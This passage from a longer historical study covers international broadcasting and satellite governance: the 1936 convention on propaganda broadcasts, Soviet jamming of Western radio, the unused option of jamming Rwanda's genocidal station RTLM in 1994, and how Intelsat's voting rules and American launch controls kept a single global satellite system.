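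Twenty-eight states signed the convention, and it came into force on 2 April 1938. A month later a British minister told parliament that the Soviet government had not ratified it (Hansard, 1938). According to the United Nations treaty record, the convention had 22 parties when war broke out in September 1939, counting Burma and Southern Rhodesia separately from Britain. Only 12 of the 28 signatories had ratified it by then. Apart from Britain and France, the parties were mostly small or distant states without large propaganda services, such as Denmark, Guatemala and New Zealand. Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States were not parties.

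Listeners in Brussels or London could hear a hostile broadcast as easily as a badly tuned transmitter, and anyone who understood the language could take notes, so poor monitoring does not explain this result. It was harder to agree on whether a statement was false, or whether the station ought to have known. But the wavelength and propaganda rules differed more in what a government gained by breaking them. A station on the wrong wavelength lost part of its audience, while a government that broadcast lies to its neighbour's citizens lost nothing at home and might weaken the neighbour. In the terms of the racing game, violations of the propaganda rules were likely to be discovered, but the penalty was close to zero.

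The convention also had no clause on war. Britain was a party throughout the Second World War, yet it ran secret stations whose announcers pretended to be disaffected Germans. Its government evidently did not think the duty of accuracy applied to broadcasts to Germany, which had never joined.

### What became of the treaty

The convention remained in force after the League, which had sponsored it, was dissolved. In 1954 the United Nations General Assembly called it an important element in the field of freedom of information and authorised a protocol to update and supplement it. Few governments supported the draft protocol, and the UN abandoned it. For most of the next two decades the convention gained few members beyond newly independent states such as Malta and Mauritius, which inherited it from Britain.

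Among communist governments, Bulgaria joined in 1972 and the Soviet Union in February 1983, 46 years after signing. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Afghanistan and Mongolia followed by 1985. All of them refused to let another member take them to arbitration or court without their consent. The Soviet Union also claimed the right to take any measures to protect its interests against breaches of the convention and "any other actions" that harmed it. Britain replied that this declaration was incompatible with the treaty's purpose if it was meant to change the convention's legal effect.

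Meanwhile Western governments were leaving the convention. The Netherlands gave notice in October 1982, France in April 1984, Australia in May 1985 and Britain that July. France explained that the convention no longer seemed compatible with its broadcasting law of July 1982, which had ended the state's monopoly and loosened its hold over programmes. A government cannot easily promise to silence stations it no longer controls. There are no reasons in the United Nations record for the other three withdrawals. Most likely those governments, too, did not want to answer for broadcasters they did not direct, especially when Soviet-bloc governments could have cited Article 1 against Western stations that carried the views of dissidents. The spread of communist membership cannot fully explain the withdrawals, since the Dutch gave notice 18 days before the UN received the Soviet ratification.

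The convention remains in force, and Liberia joined in 2005. Lawyers looking for rules against disinformation have returned to it in recent years because few other treaties prohibit false news. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's place, and Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden never left, so on paper Russia still owes them a duty to stop broadcasts that it knows to be false and likely to harm international understanding. But Russia also inherited the Soviet reservation, so no court can hear a dispute about this unless Moscow agrees. It is debatable whether wording written for radio stations in 1936 covers posts on a social network. A Nordic government that relied on the convention would have to show that it polices false news on its own private stations, the kind of duty that led France to leave.

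## Cross-border broadcasting and jamming, 1948 to 1994

After 1945 Britain and the United States kept broadcasting to foreign countries, and their most important new audience was in the Soviet Union. The BBC started a Russian service in 1946, and the Voice of America (VOA), the American government's station, added one in 1947. Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty began broadcasting from Munich in the early 1950s, the first to Eastern Europe and the second to the Soviet Union. Both presented themselves as private, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded them until the early 1970s.

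The 1936 convention did little to limit this contest, since the United States never joined it and the Soviet Union did not ratify it until 1983. The Soviet government responded with jamming, the deliberate transmission of noise or other signals to make a station unintelligible.

### How the jammers worked

Soviet transmitters began jamming VOA's Russian programmes in February 1948, at first with little success. In the spring of 1949, what Time called "a mighty barrage" almost obliterated them. BBC engineers at a receiving station in Tatsfield, south of London, were already logging the interference, and *British surveillance of postwar Soviet radio jamming* (2024) draws on their reports. The Soviets left the American transmitters at Munich alone while they carried programmes for American troops, but jammed them when the Russian programmes came on. If Munich moved to a frequency that Moscow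 was using, the Soviets jammed it anyway, even if this disrupted Moscow's own programmes. Frequency coordination breaks down when, as here, a state values silencing its neighbour more than having a clear channel for itself.

Shortwave signals reach distant listeners by bouncing off an electrically charged layer high in the atmosphere. A distant jammer can use the same route, but the layer shifts with the hour and the season, so the noise may land in the wrong place. A jammer inside a city reaches nearby receivers directly and reliably, but only over a short distance. The Soviet network used both methods. Its fullest description is in *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (1986), written by two members of the party's ruling committee. The memorandum lists 13 long-range centres, which covered about 30 percent of Soviet territory, and local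 centres in 81 cities, each effective up to about 30 km. Eighty-one circles of that radius cover about 229,000 square kilometres, or roughly 1 percent of the country.

The Soviet jamming network had a total power of about 40,000 kilowatts, more than three times that of all Europe's broadcasting stations in 1939. It covered regions where 100 to 130 million people lived, but Ligachev and Chebrikov admitted that its effectiveness varied. In mid-1969 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, estimated in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that jamming affected 80 to 85 percent of the 13 hours a day that Voice of America broadcast to the Moscow region. Some of the interference was a harsh buzz, and the rest was Radio Mayak, a Soviet station with light music and news, broadcast over the American signal.

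Reception was easier in the countryside, and even in Moscow a patient listener could often find a gap in the jamming. When Ronald Reagan addressed the Soviet people over VOA on 9 November 1985, embassy staff in Moscow heard him clearly on two or three frequencies and through varying amounts of noise on 15 others, according to the Reagan Library (1985). A projection from about 2,000 interviews in 1970 to 1972, when VOA was under constant jamming, put the station's weekly audience at 23 percent of Soviet adults, according to the Hoover Institution. The figure is rough because the people interviewed were not typical of the population, and researchers had to correct for that by computer simulation. Even half that audience would mean that a great many people were still able to listen despite the jamming.

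Estimates of the cost of jamming all come from the broadcasters' side. In the United Nations' *Third Committee, 317th Meeting* (1950), the American delegate Edith Sampson said jamming cost more than the entire American international broadcasting service. In 1987 British experts estimated $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments combined spent on the programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere*. A year later the same newspaper reported an estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars. AIB (2020), a trade association of international broadcasters, calls the claim that jamming cost more than the broadcasts a theory.

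Electricity would explain only a small part of the higher figure of $1.2 billion. If the transmitters had run at their full 40,000 kilowatts day and night and wasted half the power they drew, they would have used about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, costing $35 million at 5 cents each. Staff and equipment for more than 2,000 transmitters would have cost far more than the electricity, but a total in the hundreds of millions seems more plausible than $1.2 billion.

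### On and off with each crisis

Moscow jammed Radio Liberty without a break from 1953 to 1988. Its treatment of VOA and the BBC changed with events.

| Date | Change for VOA and the BBC | Political setting |
|---|---|---|
| February 1948 | Jamming begins | Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia |
| April 1949 | Jamming becomes far heavier | Berlin blockade, founding of NATO |
| June 1963 | Jamming stops | Thaw after the Cuban missile crisis |
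| August 1968 | Jamming resumes | Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| 1973 | Jamming stops | Détente, talks leading to the Helsinki accords |
| August 1980 | Jamming resumes | Strikes in Poland |
| January to May 1987 | Jamming stops, first for the BBC | Gorbachev's policy of openness |

According to the Cold War Radio Museum, Soviet jamming resumed on 20 August 1980, six days after workers occupied the shipyard at Gdańsk. Price (1984), in *Jamming and the Law of International Communications*, concludes that the level of jamming varied with East–West tension but followed particular crises more closely. This pattern is consistent with a government worried about what its own citizens would hear during a crisis.

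The American response to the 1968 jamming was feeble. After a month, the State Department protested that Moscow was violating the ITU convention, and the Soviet embassy rejected the protest. Kissinger thought a formal complaint to the ITU would only bring publicity. The United States could also have restarted a powerful long-wave transmitter near Munich that blotted out Radio Moscow's broadcasts to Eastern Europe, but he considered this undesirable. Nixon wrote in the margin that he wanted a protest, "strong, soon, & hard". The jamming went on for four more years.

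Threatening to jam Radio Moscow in retaliation was a poor threat because the two sides wanted different things. Washington was happy for Soviet citizens to hear American radio and for Americans to hear Radio Moscow, whose schedule the *New York Times* printed. Jamming Radio Moscow would have given up something Washington valued and deprived the Soviet government of little that it cared about. Moscow wanted the American broadcasts themselves to end.

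### The free flow of information and the right to keep it out

The United States and Britain argued against jamming at the United Nations in late 1950. Edith Sampson, for the United States, called it a flagrant violation of the principle of freedom of information. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly had adopted two years earlier, recognised a right to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Sampson also argued that jamming broke the telecommunication conventions agreed at Cairo and Atlantic City, both of which the Soviet Union had ratified. The Atlantic City convention required all stations, whatever their purpose, to avoid harmful interference with other members' services. Lord Macdonald, for Britain, added that listeners who disliked a programme could turn the set off.

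The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, replied that VOA and the BBC were waging a "psychological war" and that all nations had to protect their people from it. Poland's delegate, Michalowski, pointed out that the draft covenant on human rights allowed governments to restrict information to protect national security, public order or morals. He said a state had the same right to stop such broadcasts as it had to stop opium smuggling. In the plenary debate that December, recorded in the United Nations' *325th Plenary Meeting* (1950), another Soviet delegate called the counter-measures a lawful defence against a weapon that states had formerly used only in wartime. He cited a 1947 resolution in which the Assembly had condemned propaganda likely to threaten the peace. The Czechoslovak delegate complained that foreign stations beamed propaganda at his country for ten hours a day and gave airtime to people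 its courts had convicted.

The Soviet argument had more substance than its opponents acknowledged. Radio Free Europe was an instrument of the CIA, and some broadcasts aimed to weaken communist governments. But the radio treaties protect any station that follows the technical rules, with no exception for hostile programmes, so to a lay reader their wording seems to favour the Western position.

The Americans held that jamming was illegal, but lawyers were less sure. In 1952 the British Foreign Office's legal adviser concluded that existing conventions "did not specifically condemn jamming", and that no suitable court could hear a complaint. Schenone (1984), in *Jamming the Stations*, agrees with the Americans but calls the law inadequate and unrealistic because it provides no effective sanctions. The proposed remedy was to write limits on programme content into the ITU convention. Eytalis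 (2012), in *International Law and the Intentional Harmful Interference with Communication Satellites*, argues instead that in many cases a state may lawfully jam a broadcast it has not authorised.

The ITU's procedures did not settle such disputes. In 1957, for example, the Soviet Union accused the United States of jamming a Soviet station. Both governments claimed priority on the frequency, and the ITU's registration board never resolved the case.

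### Attempts at rules

On 14 December 1950 the General Assembly condemned jamming by 49 votes to 5 and invited governments to refrain from it. Arab, Indian and some Latin American delegates had found the original text one-sided, so they added a request that governments also refrain from "unfair attacks or slanders" against other peoples. The United States accepted this to win votes, according to the State Department's *Freedom of Information* (1950). The United States opposed a Lebanese amendment against false or distorted reports, partly because jamming governments could have read it as permission to jam.

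The resolution was not binding, and the five votes against it came from the Soviet Union and its allies, the governments it was about. *Report of the Chief of the main Directorate of Radio Communications* (Zharov, 1951), written by a Soviet official in September 1951, describes the jamming of Western broadcasts to Poland from both Soviet and Polish territory. The United Nations also wanted to include articles based on the resolution in its protocol to the 1936 convention, but it later abandoned the protocol.

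The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement among 35 states that was not a treaty. The agreement traded Western acceptance of Europe's post-war borders for Soviet promises on human contacts and information. It did not mention jamming, although newspapers later wrote that it had banned the practice. The signatories only noted that radio was spreading more information and expressed hope that this would continue. Moscow had stopped jamming VOA and the BBC two years earlier, so the passage required nothing new of it, and Soviet jamming of Radio Liberty continued throughout. The Final Act also contained a principle of non-intervention in internal affairs. Schenone reports that jamming governments claimed hostile broadcasts violated the "spirit and letter" of the accord.

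The dispute over jamming also affected shortwave planning. Shortwave had no worldwide plan like those European broadcasters drew up for medium wave. Instead, governments sent their seasonal schedules to the ITU, which pointed out clashes. At a conference held in Geneva in two sessions, in 1984 and 1987, delegates tried to replace this system with computer-generated channel assignments. But stations that expected jamming asked for many channels for one programme, as VOA did for Reagan's address, and the jammers then filled those channels and spilled into adjacent ones. Savage, in *Free Flow Versus Prior Consent*, finds that the growth of jamming more than cancelled the gains from better equipment and harmed the whole shortwave band. AIB reports that jamming stations were missing from the ITU's registers, so the planners also had to work around transmitters that did not officially exist. In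 tests, the computer could not fit in all the requests, and in 1987 the conference kept the schedule system.

Satellite television reversed the General Assembly majorities of 1950. From the early 1970s governments expected satellites to broadcast directly into foreign homes, which would be harder to jam locally. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a convention that would have let states act against unwanted broadcasts, and many developing countries, which feared a flood of American programmes, also wanted a right of prior consent. In December 1982 the Assembly adopted principles for satellite broadcasting over the opposition of the United States and many of its allies. A state planning a service aimed at another country was to notify it, consult it on request, and start only under an agreement with it. The principles also affirmed everyone's right to seek and receive information, but did not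 specify what should happen if a government refused to agree.

The principles were not binding, and the countries with the most television to export had rejected them. An ITU regulation of 1971 had already met part of their aim by requiring satellite broadcasters to reduce their signal over other countries as far as practicable, unless those countries had agreed otherwise. The United States found that rule acceptable because it covered the spread of signals, not programmes.

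### Why the jamming stopped

On 25 September 1986, Ligachev and Chebrikov proposed to the Central Committee that the Soviet Union stop jamming VOA, the BBC, Radio Beijing and Radio Korea, and use the freed transmitters to jam Radio Liberty, Radio Free Europe, West Germany's Deutsche Welle and Israel's station. They wanted better jamming, and said that covering the whole country well was technically difficult and expensive. They considered VOA and the BBC biased but thought they at least tried to appear impartial, and believed Radio Beijing and Radio Korea convinced nobody. Their reasons were practical, and they did not cite the ITU convention or the Helsinki Final Act.

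Less than three weeks later, at the Reykjavik summit, Mikhail Gorbachev suggested to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop jamming in return for access to American radio facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Possibility of Swap of Radio Programs with Soviets*. Two of Gorbachev's most senior colleagues had just advised him to stop jamming without asking for anything in return. Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency, liked the idea of a swap, but many officials in Washington did not.

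Moscow stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987 and redirected the transmitters to jam Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty, much as the memorandum had proposed. It stopped jamming VOA in May. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets to Continue Jamming 2 Stations* that a Soviet spokesman called this "an act of good will" and credited glasnost, the policy of openness. The jamming of Radio Liberty ended on 29 November 1988, a week before Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan and President-elect George Bush. An engineer at the station said that between 2,000 and 2,500 jammers had shut down in the Soviet Union.

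*Surprise Action Seen as Good-Will Gesture*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported several explanations from American officials for why Moscow stopped jamming. They said video and audio cassettes had made it impossible to seal a country off, so the expense no longer made sense. Soviet officials had privately told them that jamming made Moscow look foolish and gave the stations the appeal of forbidden fruit. Moscow also wanted to host an international human rights conference in 1991, and jamming gave Western governments a reason to refuse.

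The end of Soviet jamming in late 1988 is the best case for saying that a rule mattered. The Helsinki states were meeting in Vienna to review the accords, and the Soviet Union needed their consent for a conference it wanted to host. In January 1989 they promised to let people receive foreign stations that followed the ITU's radio regulations. This promise was much clearer than the passage in the 1975 accords, but it came about seven weeks after the Soviet Union stopped jamming. The review meetings probably affected the timing by giving Moscow something to gain. The decision owed more to Gorbachev's wish for a more open press at home, and without that the meetings would have had little effect.

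The main powers accepted these rules only where they were old or vague. Both superpowers belonged to the ITU and signed the Helsinki Final Act, but the Soviet bloc voted against the 1950 resolution and the United States voted against the 1982 principles. Behaviour changed with crises and leaders. In practice, the rule against harmful interference lapsed whenever Moscow felt threatened, although it kept working for ships, aircraft and most ordinary stations. Military use was hardly an issue. Soviet delegates in 1950 defended jamming as protection against propaganda, which they called a form of attack, and did not invoke the military exemption.

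### Rwanda, 1994

In 1994, the rule against jamming was part of the reason the United States did not jam Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private Rwandan station run by extremists. On 6 April that year, somebody shot down the Rwandan president's plane, and Hutu extremists began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu. Estimates of the number killed over about 100 days range from half a million to nearly a million. RTLM urged listeners to join in, named people to kill and told the killers where to find them.

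In 1994, human rights groups and members of Congress asked the Clinton administration to jam RTLM, the radio station inciting genocide in Rwanda. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (Metzl, 1997) describes six air force aircraft, known as Commando Solo, that could block a station and broadcast something else on its frequency. On 5 May, Frank Wisner, the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, advised the White House against jamming. Wisner's memorandum, included in the declassified papers edited by Ferroggiaro (2001), called it "ineffective and expensive" and suggested helping the relief effort instead. He cited Rwanda's mountains and the danger to a slow aircraft, according to The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*. Flying the aircraft would have cost $8,500 an hour.

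Officials also knew little about the station. Mann (1994) explained in *Rwandan Radios*, a State Department intelligence memorandum of 3 May, that American monitors listening from Nairobi could not pick up RTLM, which seemed not to use shortwave. They had second-hand reports that shelling had put it off the air on 17 April. Tatsfield had logged Soviet jamming from hundreds of miles away, but a low-powered local station could broadcast calls for murder without any foreign government hearing them.

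Accounts differ on how much the law mattered. Hazlett argues in *Resistance to Genocidal Governments* that international communications law was the primary reason for doing nothing. *Killing the Microphone* (Pauli, 2010) notes that Metzl, a former White House and UN official who interviewed people at the Pentagon and the State Department, considers it a small but significant reason. Metzl's view fits better with Wisner's practical objections. An administration determined to act could have found legal grounds, since the Genocide Convention obliges its parties to prevent genocide and makes direct and public incitement a crime. The UN Charter also lets the Security Council order the interruption of radio communications. Rwanda's government held a seat on the Council that year but could not veto such an order.

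The objection on cost looks weak, since at $8,500 an hour, keeping one aircraft over or near Rwanda day and night for the ten weeks after Wisner's memorandum would have come to about $14 million. It is harder to say whether jamming would have worked. Senator Edward Kennedy, in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994), proposed jamming from a neighbouring country, which would have reduced the risk to the crew. He also reported that RTLM had appealed for an end to the killing on one day in mid-May, when the UN's human rights commissioner was due to visit, and that deaths had fallen noticeably. They rose again when the commissioner left and the incitement resumed. The organisers may have passed the same orders to the militias by other means, so the episode does not prove that stopping the broadcasts would have saved lives, but it was a good reason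 to try. Human Rights Watch later argued that jamming would have ended the broadcast of specific orders and shown that the outside world rejected them.

In 1997 Metzl proposed a UN unit to monitor hate broadcasts, answer them and, in extreme cases, jam them. Richard Richter, director of the American-funded Radio Free Asia, feared that this precedent would make China want to jam his broadcasts. His worry was fair, because the Soviet Union had also described its jamming as a defence against incitement. To address this problem, Pauli would define the exception narrowly, using research on when broadcasts move people to violence. The test would consider who is speaking, what other sources listeners have, and whether killing has already begun. RTLM would have met such a test by mid-April 1994. In 2003 a UN tribunal convicted two of its leaders of genocide and incitement.

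## Communications satellites and Intelsat, 1962 to 2001

Most of the governments that wrote the telegraph and radio treaties already had the technology or could buy it. But in the early 1960s only the United States had built and launched communications satellites, and only the Soviet Union looked able to do so soon. The US government offered other countries a share in a single global system, run by an organisation that became known as Intelsat. The US government also withheld rockets and satellite technology from governments that might build a competing system.

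A communications satellite relays telephone calls and television between ground stations. A satellite orbiting about 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot and a ground station's antenna can stay pointed at it. Three such geostationary satellites can serve nearly all of the inhabited world. Satellites at medium altitude cross the sky within hours, so a system that uses them needs many more satellites, as well as expensive ground antennas that can follow one satellite and then pick up the next.

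### Why the United States shared its lead

AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told federal regulators in 1960 that it planned a global satellite system. Two years later Congress instead created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build one with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares, the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

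Comsat did not need foreign money to start. It raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share offering and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes copying Intelsat for an international AI project, finds that other countries put no substantial pressure on Washington to share. American officials committed to a joint system before working out the details.

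The Kennedy administration wanted a victory in the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's report recommended a moon landing and a global communications satellite system, and Kennedy announced both plans in May. The satellite system offered a quicker success because the United States already led in that field.

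Officials also hoped to win over developing countries, many of which depended on the cables of their former colonial rulers. AT&T was unlikely to serve them because most telephone traffic ran between North America and Europe, and the medium-altitude satellites it was developing needed ground stations that poor countries could hardly afford. An AT&T system would probably have been ready sooner, but it would have been a monopoly, and the company would have handled negotiations with foreign governments, which the State Department wanted to conduct itself.

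The United States spent little on satellite communications for developing countries. In March 1966 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 342* (1966) directed officials to encourage selected countries to build ground stations, preferably with their own resources. Agencies could not request special funds for the purpose.

The Americans also had limited control to give up by sharing ownership, because even a wholly American system would have needed foreign consent. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so foreign governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. ITU conferences, where each country had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies. Offering other countries part-ownership was a good way to obtain their consent.

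### Bargaining from a monopoly

In February 1964 American diplomats wrote in a position paper that their bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. They expected Europe to accept American management at first in return for assurances about the permanent organisation, and this was roughly the bargain that followed. The paper is in the State Department's document collection *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*.

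The US government kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. Comsat wanted to negotiate with each government separately, but 22 European governments had formed a joint conference and insisted on negotiating together. The Americans brought in Australia, Canada and Japan as a counterweight. Britain was content with weighted voting. *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015) reports that British officials took the International Monetary Fund as their model, and that the system gave Western Europe more influence than most of the world had.

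The United States had invited the Soviet Union to talks several times since February 1963. When Moscow accepted a year later, Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, suggested meeting in June, when an agreement with Europe would be far enough along to minimise "the risks of Soviet participation". In Geneva that June, the Soviet delegates complained that the Americans had based control of the system on telephone traffic and paid little attention to television. They also objected that the founders could impose harsh terms on countries that joined later. Chayes replied that American law and the agreements would prevent this, but the Soviet Union stayed out.

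### The voting rules of 1964

The interim agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, and their text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed one agreement, and each government's chosen telecommunications body signed a second. Comsat signed the second for the United States. Each signatory's quota reflected its expected traffic and set its share of the costs, ownership and votes.

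The United States had a quota of 61 percent, fifteen Western European signatories had a combined 30.5 percent, and Australia, Canada and Japan had a combined 8.5 percent. (Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1 percent, apparently a transposition of two digits.) Countries that joined later could receive original quotas totaling no more than 17 percent, and the existing members' quotas shrank in proportion. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent (Forethought gives 50.5). If it had started at 60.1 percent, it could have fallen to 49.9, below a majority.

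The governing committee had to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary business, so the United States could win a vote alone. On fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and charges, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5. For some urgent decisions, such as the choice of satellites for the first global system, the margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days.

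If Comsat proposed a design for those satellites before newcomers diluted the quotas, the United States would need the support of partners holding 12.5 votes in addition to its own 61.

| Members in favour | Votes beyond the American 61 | Within 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 8.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Australia, Canada and Japan | 8.5 | Fails | Passes |
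| United States, France and West Germany | 12.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 14.5 | Passes | Passes |

If all the Western Europeans opposed the design, they could only delay it for two months, because Australia, Canada and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 votes that the United States needed beyond its own. The negotiators almost certainly knew this. The Europeans also could not block a meeting by staying away, because a quorum required the same margin of 8.5 votes. No proposal could pass against the United States, since all the other members together had only 39 votes.

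If newcomers had taken up their full 17 percent, the United States would have become slightly more dependent on others, because the combined votes of Australia, Canada and Japan would have fallen to about 7.1 and it would have needed another partner. In practice, the committee took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The voting rules probably still mattered, because members had little reason to force a vote they expected to lose.

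### What members received

Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their quotas. The treaty initially estimated the cost at $200 million, of which Britain owed $16.8 million and Ireland $700,000. Members earned a return on this money from user charges and could own their own ground stations. Countries outside Intelsat could lease circuits but had no vote.

Members could also use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's satellites. This right excluded rocket technology. Europe therefore could not legally use the technology it received for free in a competing system.

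Intelsat had to spread its contracts among members in rough proportion to their quotas, but only when bids were equal on quality, price and delivery. American companies therefore won nearly everything at first. *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (CIA, 1970) estimates the foreign share of procurement at zero for the first generation of satellites, 3 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. It rose to between 28 and 37 percent for the fourth, after European firms gained experience and their governments complained.

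Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit over the Atlantic in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone circuits or one television channel. The system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. After its first ten years, COMSAT reported that the network had ground stations in 49 countries.

### Armed forces go their own way

In October 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, delayed plans for a separate military satellite system so that officials could explore sharing one with Comsat. The European governments discussed the idea in March 1964 and called it a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in a system that reserved half its capacity for the American armed forces.

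Chet Holifield, who chaired a House subcommittee on military operations, also opposed sharing the satellites. He wrote to President Johnson in May 1964 that the armed forces should not have to wait for a company that answered to shareholders and foreign partners. He added that geostationary satellites would not meet the military's specifications. This seems to conflict with Forethought's account, in which the Pentagon's preference for geostationary satellites was one reason for avoiding an AT&T system. Military offices may have disagreed about what they needed.

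The United States built a separate military satellite system, so Intelsat carried little military traffic and did not need a military exemption like the one in the radio treaties. Washington promised to use suitable commercial circuits for ordinary government traffic, and it encouraged selected allies to pay for access to its military satellites instead of building their own.

### Memorandum 338

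Members of Intelsat had reasons to defect. Suppose the satellites cost $100 million a year regardless of traffic, and members use 1,000 circuits. Each circuit must bring in $100,000 a year. If a group of countries moves 200 circuits to its own satellite, the charge for each of the remaining 800 rises to $125,000, which gives other members a reason to leave too. The United States feared this process. A regional group could also subsidise its satellite, whereas Intelsat had to cover its own costs.

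In September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy to deter such defections, and his national security adviser notified the departments concerned in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965). The strict policy required foreign governments to promise in writing that they would use American help consistently with the Intelsat agreements. By 1967 officials worried that it was antagonising Europe and would encourage the independent systems it was meant to prevent. In July Bundy's successor circulated a slightly looser version, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967).

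The revised policy let officials refuse to provide a technology if it was critical to building communications satellites and they had determined that the recipient would use it against the single global system. The restrictions covered rockets, which a country needed to compete with Intelsat, as well as complete satellites, components of both, detailed engineering drawings, manufacturing processes and launches. Foreign buyers could still buy ground stations, which their countries needed to use Intelsat, and could still obtain general descriptions of satellites, ordinary scientific publications and the inventions that Intelsat shared with its members.

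Officials judged requests case by case through the existing export-licensing system, which later governments used for broader controls on satellites. Officials did not have to accept the applicant's own account of its plans. Allies that wanted military satellites faced a similar test of whether their plans fitted the American defence system.

The offer and the refusal reinforced each other. Membership gave countries service and some influence without the cost of developing a satellite, and the refusal made it harder to leave. In the terms of the racing game, the penalty for building a rival was large and discovery was almost certain, because a government without a rocket had to ask for a launch. Rockets were therefore a chokepoint, and in November 1968 James O'Connell, the White House's telecommunications director, called launches "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments"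 to Intelsat. His advice is in O'Malley and O'Connell (1968), *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*.

### Symphonie

France and West Germany, both founding members of Intelsat, tested the policy in June 1967 when they agreed to merge their national projects into Symphonie, a pair of geostationary satellites over the Atlantic. Each would carry two television channels or several hundred telephone circuits. Their beams would cover Europe, the Middle East, most of Africa and the Americas from Montreal to Buenos Aires. CIA analysts thought the two governments wanted to close the technological gap with the United States and win more Intelsat contracts. France in particular also wanted a stronger voice in international negotiations.

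The sponsors described Symphonie as an experiment, which would have made it eligible for American help. But French officials soon indicated that they saw it as the first stage of a working system. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch the satellites for a fee if the two sides could agree that they were experimental. A French official told the American embassy in Paris that he regretted the narrow definition of an experiment, which seemed to exclude regular government traffic.

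O'Connell opposed relaxing the rules even for Canada, which wanted a satellite for domestic use. He warned that if Washington launched a Canadian satellite outside Intelsat, France would immediately ask for the same treatment. France's wider plan was to turn Intelsat into a loose confederation of regional systems, with the United States leading in the Americas, France in Europe and Africa, and possibly the Soviet Union in Asia.

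Washington then made Europe a larger offer. In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told European ministers that they could buy American launches if Europe contributed substantially to the space shuttle and NASA's other plans for after the moon landings. He hoped Europe would give up its own rocket. The offer would cover a European communications satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it, which the Europeans understood to require a two-thirds vote.

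After Comsat protested, Johnson told its president in January 1971 that a European satellite would instead need the support of two-thirds of Intelsat's members (*Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*). Intelsat had 77 members, so a European project would need 52 supporters rather than the 26 that were enough under the October terms, and 26 opponents could now block it. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that members would approve a project that the United States opposed as harmful to Intelsat. That September Washington stopped requiring a contribution to the shuttle but kept the two-thirds condition.

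Symphonie's expected cost rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970, partly because France and West Germany insisted on dividing the contracts equally. In spring 1970 the two countries failed to buy several important components from American manufacturers, although the CIA does not say whether Washington had refused export licences. Europe's rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. France and West Germany asked both superpowers for a launch, but the Soviet space agency could not provide one before 1976.

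France and West Germany accepted NASA's terms in June 1974, and the two Symphonie satellites were launched from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but not commercial ones. The US refusal to launch Symphonie for commercial use achieved its immediate purpose, since the satellites never competed with Intelsat.

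The American chokepoint on launches also gave Europe a reason to build its own rocket. European governments endorsed Ariane in July 1973, eleven months before the agreement to launch Symphonie, so the condition in that final contract cannot explain their decision. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* nevertheless credits the condition with driving European space decisions for years. Several years of shifting American promises probably helped France make its case. France had wanted an independent rocket anyway, while Britain preferred to buy American launches. Ariane first flew in December 1979, ending the chokepoint after about fifteen years, and by the mid-1990s it had most of the world's commercial launch market.

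### The 1973 agreements and the end of the single system

The 1964 agreements had committed members to negotiate a permanent organisation. Talks began in February 1969 and led to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much traffic the country sent, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. Each government had one vote in a new assembly.

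Members could now set up regional satellites if these were technically compatible with Intelsat and did not cause it significant economic harm. The assembly could only make recommendations on such projects, although the United States had initially wanted its decisions to be binding. The United States partly made up for this through its launch policy, treating the assembly's vote as binding when it decided whether to provide a rocket.

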